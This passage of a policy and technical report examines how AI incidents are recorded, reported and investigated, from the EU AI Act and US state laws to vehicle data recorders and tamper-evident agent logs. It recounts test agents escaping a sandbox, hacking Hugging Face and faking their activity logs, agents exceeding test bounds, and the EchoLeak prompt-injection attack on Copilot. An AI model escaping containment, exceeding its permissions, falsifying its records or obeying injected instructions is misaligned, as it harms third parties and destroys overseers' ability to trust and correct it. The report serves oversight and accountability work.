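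Military systems have no such substitute. Article 2 excludes any system supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The munition that struck the tractor would need no log under the Act, and the farm workers' families could not use Article 86. If an army lent a surveillance drone to the police, the Act could cover that use, because the purpose would no longer be exclusively military.

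### What US states require of frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't involve judging what their models produce.

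Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition is the same in each. Three of its four categories require harm to have happened: theft of a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and catastrophes with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

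California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer later learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to. The state's public-records law does not cover these reports, so from 2028 the public will receive only an annual summary that names nobody. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation.

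### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident

Soon afterwards, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt, so under these definitions only the fourth category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the reporting duty that month. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test. That might count as deceiving OpenAI, but the agents might just have used every means available, and it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they did. The requirement about testing was arguably met, since OpenAI meant the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last element, which concerned the risk of mass death, looked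 hardest. An intrusion with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass death, and any gain in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, which is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. On their reading, a company is not exempt from the duty merely because its model was being tested.

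California's officials reached the same result as both. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside researchers to whom OpenAI had given access reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside the company had in July, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. The duty to report therefore depended partly on a fact that the public learned only from a voluntary review. Arnold and Llerena had objected to this feature of the laws because a report is supposed to start the inquiry that finds such facts.

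OpenAI did notify the AI Office in Brussels. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a duty separate from the one for high-risk systems. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, doubts that the Act clearly required OpenAI to report this incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for systems with a particular use, and "harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither is binding.

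A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. Herbosch answers that a second model, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part. Because that model brought the incident within the Act, a proper report had to cover the internal one too. This reading seems reasonable, but it depends on a coincidence, and an incident involving only internal models might go unreported. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

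Regulators can at least ask questions after they receive a report. In November the European Commission asked the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Reports without investigations

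If the states had lowered their thresholds enough that OpenAI had to report, California would have received a date and a brief description. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

This omission is serious for an opaque system. A short statement can truthfully record that an agent left its test environment and used stolen credentials, but not explain why it did so. To find the reason, an investigator needs at least the transcripts and preferably the exact version of the model, but a developer may delete the transcripts and replace the model in the ordinary course of business. American courts penalise parties who destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit, but this is little help if no one outside the company knows there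 is anything to sue over.

LawAI's proposals for amending SB 53 support LaRoche's view. LawAI notes that the law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state's Department of Justice does have general powers of investigation, and the attorney general has announced an inquiry into the OpenAI hack. But LawAI wants the office itself to be able to demand documents, question witnesses, require developers to investigate specific questions, bring in outside experts to inspect the systems, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. LawAI would also replace the present triggers with observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows.

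The EU asks for more, but still mainly from the developer. Its code of practice for general-purpose models calls for incident reports with a root-cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to those outputs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that nobody has to commission an independent investigation. It recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying the data that developers must preserve.

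In October 2026, three US federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies call on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes, write an after-action report, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The practices apply when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected.

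Hoefer's example is a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, so the episode would be hard to fit into the state laws' categories. It looks like the kind of event described in the federal practices, but those are voluntary. Developers in the United States therefore have to report little detail about an incident, and they can choose whether to carry out the investigation that would explain it.

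Compulsory reporting can discourage candour, because a frank report may reveal what engineers knew and when. As Hoefer notes, that information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repetition. The army's after-action reviews face the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. The paper suggests separate channels for the two purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbours", which would protect developers who report early and frankly.

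### Recorders, crash reports and inspectors for vehicles

Road vehicles have a longer history of accident law, and regulators have a decade of experience with automated driving. They have set rules for data recorders, accident reports and investigators, but no country has combined all three into a mature system.

UN vehicle regulations, which the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply, cover two kinds of data recorder. Regulation No. 157 requires cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways, with a human ready to take over, to record when the system switched on or off, asked the human to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. Regulation No. 160 covers a separate event data recorder, which captures a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. EU law keeps the event recorder's data anonymous and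 lets authorities use it only for accident research, so the data is more useful for studying crashes in general than for one injured person's case.

The first recorder shows whether the human or the car was driving, which can decide who is liable. Neither recorder shows why a network failed to brake.

In the United States, the strongest tool is mandatory crash reporting. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under a standing order, to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report a crash if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian. Most less serious crashes go into a monthly report. The order applies if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so nobody has to decide first whether the software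 was at fault or whether the crash points to a larger danger. LawAI recommends this kind of observable trigger for frontier models. NHTSA publishes the reports, with some details withheld as business secrets, and can open a defect investigation and order a recall.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the value and limits of the order. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one.

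Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the dragging happened because the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software had therefore tried to pull the car over when it should have kept it where it was. Engineers learned what to correct from that finding, which the standing order had not required anyone to produce.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for investigators to examine incidents involving self-driving cars. Under the Act, the human in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company is responsible instead. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds safety information from them, and the penalties are heavier if death or serious injury follows. A company that made an omission like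 Cruise's could therefore be prosecuted, as could certain senior managers.

The Act also creates statutory inspectors who investigate incidents involving these vehicles. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. Their purpose is to identify, understand and reduce risks, and the Act states that it is not to establish blame or liability. Police and prosecutors still deal with crimes, a division that resembles the separate channels Wei and Heim recommend. The government modelled the inspectors on the branches that investigate air, sea and rail accidents.

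How well inspectors will cope with neural networks is unknown because they have no track record yet. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full Act into operation in the second half of 2027. The Act gives inspectors access to people and evidence, but it cannot ensure that anyone knows how to work out the cause of an incident from a network's weights.

The table compares the regimes. "Explanation" means an explanation owed to a person whom a decision has affected.

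| Regime | Record | Report | Investigation | Explanation | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (listed uses from December 2027) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | By the provider, with notice to authorities before alterations that could affect the evidence | On request, for most listed uses | National authority and the Commission |
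| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer's documentation of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Developer's root-cause analysis, under a voluntary code | None | AI Office |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No specified incident evidence | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | None specified | None | State officials, with anonymous yearly summaries for the public in California and New York |
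| US federal practices for AI developers (voluntary) | Preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs | Channels to three federal agencies | Developer's root-cause analysis and after-action report | None | The developer, and agencies with which it shares |
| UN and EU vehicle rules | Driving-status recorder for automated lane keeping, plus a crash recorder in new EU cars | Varies by country and vehicle type | Left mainly to national authorities | None | Authorities, with EU crash-recorder data limited to research |
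| US crash-reporting order | No recorder required by the order | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for most others | At NHTSA's discretion | None | NHTSA, and the public in partly redacted form |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full operation planned for late 2027) | Set through the authorisation scheme | Safety information from the responsible company | Statutory inspectors, who do not assign blame | None | Government, on the model of accident branches that publish their reports |

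## What the system must record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but, for most of them, lets the provider decide what to record. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) makes a more specific proposal. It argues that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

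### The ethical black box

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. One record in the box identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another counts the stored entries and dates the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which can hold the following, among other things:

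| What the recorder stores | How often | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to each motor, and the positions the motors reached | Every 2 seconds by default | Separates a bad command from a motor that failed to carry it out |
| Touch, infrared and other short-range sensors | Every 2 seconds by default | Shows what information the robot had about nearby obstacles |
| Camera frames | Perhaps every 10 seconds, or less often | Lets people see the scene |
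| A user's commands and the robot's replies | When they occur | Shows whether a person told the robot to act |
| A decision code, with an optional reason | Not specified | Links the action to the program's stated grounds |
| The robot's clock time, beside the recorder's own | In every robot data record | Lets a reviewer correct for a difference between the clocks |

In a sample entry, a two-wheeled robot turns left and the recorder stores decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The entry also includes raised readings from two of the robot's eight infrared sensors, so a reviewer can compare the stated reason with the evidence.

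Recording a reason for each decision works well for a robot with programmed rules, because the reason can be the name of the rule that applied. The maker of a neural network would have to generate the reason some other way, and the format does not ensure that the explanation is faithful. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a black box would reveal "exactly why" a robot had decided wrongly, but it was describing a robot with a separate component for ethical reasoning, whose internal states the box would store.

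The draft also requires little. Each robot data record needs only its size, date and time, the robot's clock time, and a checksum (a short code that reveals accidental corruption), so a robot could comply without recording any of its decisions. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, a 2022 post on Robohub, Winfield called the draft incomplete and asked for comments. By then, his project had built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

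Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. A recorder with room for 400 entries, as in one of the draft's examples, would hold about 13 minutes of data at one entry every two seconds. If care home staff left a robot running for 15 minutes after it knocked someone over, the recorder would overwrite the evidence.

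A log entry every two seconds may be enough for a slow indoor robot, but a car travelling at 44 mph covers about 39 metres in that time.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the car's approach from data it obtained from Uber. This timeline comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

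| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane | None |
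| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

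The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous locations, which it needed to work out that she was crossing the road. It treated objects it classified as "other" as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

Uber's engineers had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision needed a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

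Reviewers can use the record to work out which fault came first. Based on the logged speeds, the SUV was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. Within Uber's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring brake delay. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. If the software had correctly predicted the woman's path at 2.6 seconds, the SUV could therefore have avoided the collision even with the braking limits unchanged.

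The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Its evidence of her distraction came from a camera facing into the car, which showed that she began looking down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The sensor log alone would have shown only that nobody took the wheel until the last moment.

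The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash identifies the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, and describes a test that Uber ran with the stored sensor data. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version contained several changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one of them. But Uber could run the test only because the car had stored its sensor data as well as the software's output.

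### When one network does the driving

Investigators could reconstruct the crash in this detail because Uber's system was modular. One part classified objects, another predicted their paths, and a third planned the car's movements. Each passed a named result to the next, and the car logged those results. According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main advantage of modular systems is that engineers can identify which part malfunctioned.

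An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these parts with one trained network, which turns camera images and other inputs into steering or a planned path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that such systems tend to be simpler, with fewer components, but are hard to interpret. If an end-to-end car had hit the woman in Tempe, its log might have contained the images, the speed and the steering commands. Investigators would have seen her appear in the video about two seconds before impact, and the car fail to brake. The log would not have shown whether the network had missed her, treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

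Some developers add extra outputs to an end-to-end network, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes these outputs as useful clues to how a network represents a scene, but of little help in understanding its inner workings. If the map included a pedestrian, a reviewer would know that the network contained that information, but the part that chose the car's path might not have used it.

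Gagvani and colleagues built a planner that has no such map. It takes images from one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route, proposes several paths, scores them, and chooses the one with the lowest score. From a log of the scores, a reviewer could see that driving on had scored lower than braking, but not why it had.

The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the planner's internal activity as a few active "features" out of many, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning. Some features responded consistently when they edited the images, for instance by changing a traffic light. Strengthening individual features changed the planned steering and braking in predictable ways.

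Clusters of features also matched the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, though this is less impressive because the route was one of the planner's inputs. The camera image alone accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the route and recent motion. A feature that was active just before a crash might therefore reflect the car's speed rather than the pedestrian. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) similarly breaks a driving model's internal activity into concepts and measures how much each affects the score of a possible path.

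Because of these methods, a recorder should store the network's exact inputs and weights. An analyst can then recompute the network's internal activity and study it with any method, including those invented after the crash. A compressed picture saved every ten seconds would not allow this.

A much simpler record can show who was in control. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that the driver had engaged the software but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

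### What to keep from a software agent's run

The evidence from a software agent is mostly text. Such an agent usually combines a language model with scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and tools such as a browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. The paper sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three types.

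System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to one use. They include an ambiguous request, a broken tool, or a web page with false information.

Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. An agent adding card payments to a website might overlook existing payment code, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

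They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

| Type of cause | Possible cause in EchoLeak | Records that would test it |
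|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding failed to block the malicious input or the confidential output | Scaffolding logs, design documents, and a change log that covers the fix |
| Contextual | An email with hidden instructions reached an inbox that Copilot could read | The email as the model received it, and a list of Copilot's tools and permissions |
| Cognitive | The model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them and complied anyway | Intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the model's outputs |

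Public accounts were enough to suggest these causes but not to test them. The two cognitive explanations, for example, would need different remedies. If the model confused the attacker's text with the user's, marking outside text more clearly might help. If it recognised the text as an attacker's and complied anyway, the developer would have to examine how it trained the model to treat such instructions. The reasoning trace is the record in the table most likely to show which explanation is right, although Ezell and colleagues warn that traces do not always reflect the model's actual reasoning.

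Not everyone would keep the trace. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic safety rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment
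- the versions of the software
- any other agent that had delegated the task

They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it may expose private or proprietary information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The eight fields are useful for settling disputes over whether an action was authorized. If an agent deletes a company's database, they show which command ran, which safety rule allowed it and whether a person approved it. Recording the proposed action separately from the executed command serves the same purpose as recording both a motor's command and its position. The fields would be much less useful for deciding between the two cognitive explanations of EchoLeak. A developer who wants to learn why an agent acted should therefore keep the trace as well, with tighter limits on who may read it.

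Logs can also leave out the detail that made an action harmful. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a draft internet standard for identifying and authorising agents. The standard's minimum audit record includes the action an agent requested but not particulars such as the recipient of an email. An investigator could learn that an agent had sent a message without learning that it went to a journalist. Logs should also record a tool's state before and after an agent uses it, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, because a log of clicks may not show what was already in a shopping cart.

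### Retention, privacy and repeat runs

Records must be kept long enough for reviewers to use them. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, uses the term "AI forensic readiness" for preparations that include preserving digital evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. A company that finds an agent's mistaken payments in its quarterly accounts could easily miss the 30-day limit. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies only to high-risk systems.

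Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a default period, which the developer can extend if an incident needs further investigation. They also recommend a longer period where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions, buy things through users' accounts or read material about weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their data unless the law requires it. A law firm might want one to protect its clients. If the firm's agent then leaked a file, the developer might have no transcript, and investigators would have to rely on whatever the firm had logged. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce misuse. Those rules would do little to help when an honest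 customer's agent malfunctions.

Keeping evidence conflicts less with protecting privacy if the recorder stores sensitive content separately from the facts about each action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the fact and outcome of every decision. An investigator could still confirm that the agent had permission to use its email tool, but could no longer read the message. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the auditor can read everything in that batch.

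Investigators may also want to repeat the run, which takes more than a transcript. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and a number called the seed starts the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both, along with the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system. Developers should also be ready to give investigators the scaffolding code and access to the same version of the model. The log must include the full text of every tool result, since a web page may have changed by the time anyone repeats the run.

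Change logs matter because one product name can cover many different systems. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that changes which had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. Even OpenAI, which had made the changes, was unsure of the cause, so an outside investigator who knew only the name "GPT-4o" would have had little chance of finding it.

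### Separate storage, clocks and hash chains

Uber supplied the data for the Tempe timeline, and the NTSB needed to be able to trust it. An owner can make a record more trustworthy by sending it to storage that the autonomous system cannot alter, such as write-once storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. The recorder should also be a separate program or device, because an agent that can edit its own log could erase the record of a mistake by accident or in pursuit of its task.

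Records from different devices also need a common time. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.18 seconds before the operator took the wheel. If separate devices had logged the two events with clocks a fifth of a second apart, the records could have shown them in the wrong order. A slight communication delay did prevent the NTSB from telling whether the planned slowdown had begun before she took over. Synchronising the clocks regularly and logging the difference between them can reduce timing errors. Numbering the entries also helps preserve their order. In the ethical black box standard's sample log, a command to run is timestamped almost eleven seconds earlier than the entry before it, presumably by mistake, but the entry numbers still show the intended order.

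A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can in practice find different data that matches it. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it. If eᵢ is the entry at position i and hᵢ is its code, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

As a toy example, suppose a car logs speeds of 44, 43 and 39 mph. Let H(h, e) be the remainder when 7h + e is divided by 101, and start with h₀ = 0. Someone later changes the second speed to 33 mph.

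| Entry | Original speed | Original code | Altered speed | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 43 | 48 | 33 | 38 |
| 3 | 39 | 72 | 39 | 2 |

If the forger changes only the speed, the stored code of 48 no longer matches the second entry. The forger can recompute the codes from there on, but the final code then becomes 2, and anyone who kept the original 72 will notice. This toy function would be easy to defeat, so real recorders use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long.

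The protection depends on someone else holding a copy of the latest code. Otherwise, a person with full control of the log can rewrite it from the beginning or cut off the end, and the chain will still look intact. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator may show signs of tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. The operator can therefore send the latest code at intervals to an outside timestamping service or a public log.

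Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits. For disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, they publish the codes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In tests on artificial workloads, the full system caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the codes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

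### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it. If a faulty speedometer had reported 33 mph in the toy example, the codes would have been 44, 38 and 2 from the start, and every check would have passed. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not guarantee that every event reaches their recorder, or that entries are true once an attacker controls the machine.

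AI agents have altered records of their own activity, including in the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Faulty software can also leave gaps in these records without any attempt to deceive.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects false records. The harness, the program that runs an agent's tools, usually also writes the agent's log. The researchers modified one harness to falsify its log as it ran, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 logs.

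A second recorder, outside the harness, exposed all 28. It logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. The researchers compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the outside record was an omission from the log, and anything found only in the log was an invention or an alteration. In a later test, with the rules of comparison fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People and AI models who read only the logs did much worse. The AI reader that best told altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones.

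The outside recorder also caught a fault that the researchers had not planted. The unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that request several tools at once. It then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and the saved logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework itself. The experiments had limits, since no task ran for more than seven minutes and the researchers made most of the false entries themselves.

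Zhao uses an invented firm to show how a second record changes what an auditor can conclude. The firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

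Proving that every email was approved is harder. The agent's signed log might pass every check and list three emails when the gateway had delivered four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. To support the claim, the firm would need an independent record that would reveal any unapproved email. Even a complete set of approvals would not show whether the person who gave them understood what they were approving.

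A second recorder can also receive false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The outside record of messages therefore contained the same false result. The record of running programs still held the test's exit code, a number a program returns to indicate success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

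The operator of the outside recorder might also falsify its records. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found that all of them exactly matched the recorded versions. A customer with a zero-retention contract could not count on having those copies.

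## How people conduct a review

People must interpret even a complete and accurate record, and they can overlook faults that it plainly shows. In an experiment with a game-playing program, reviewers without a set procedure found about 8% of the known faults shown on the screen. Several groups have tried to organise reviews better, mostly with small numbers of volunteers and fairly simple systems.

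### After-Action Review for AI

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's after-action review for people who have to judge an AI agent. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure, called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). The facilitator questions one reviewer instead of leading a group discussion, and the reviewer has to decide when to rely on the agent.

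| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the setting and how the review will work |
| 2. Explain the objective | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. Say what should happen | The reviewer answers before watching the next part of the replay |
| 4. Say what happened | The reviewer watches, then describes the events |
| 5. Say why it happened | The reviewer gives a reason, then studies the agent's explanation and tries again |
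| 6. Learn from the decision | The reviewer says whether to trust the agent with such decisions, and what to change |
| 7. Learn from the whole session | The reviewer sums up what went well, what went badly and what to do differently |

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the replay, and notes anything good, bad or interesting on index cards.

The agent under review played a game that the researchers built in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Two computer players each defend one base in an upper lane and one in a lower lane. Every round, they spend their income on buildings that produce three kinds of troops, each strong against one of the others. The troops then march and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If every base survives 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

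The agent relies mainly on three neural networks. One ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the state of the game after both players have moved, and a third estimates the chance of winning from that state. The agent searches two rounds ahead and makes the purchase that scores best if the opponent replies well. Reviewers saw part of this search as a tree diagram showing a few possible purchases, the opponent's likely replies, the predicted results and the estimated chances of winning.

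Unlike many explanations of neural networks, the diagram showed real steps in the agent's calculation. But it did not show how the networks produced their numbers, and one reviewer asked, "Where does the % come from?"

### What reviewers found and missed

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure on 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Each session lasted up to two hours, including about 50 minutes on steps 3 to 6. Many students said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found them unhelpful. All 11 evaluated the agent's decisions and gave reasons at least once, but the researchers rated the kind of reasoning, not whether it was right.

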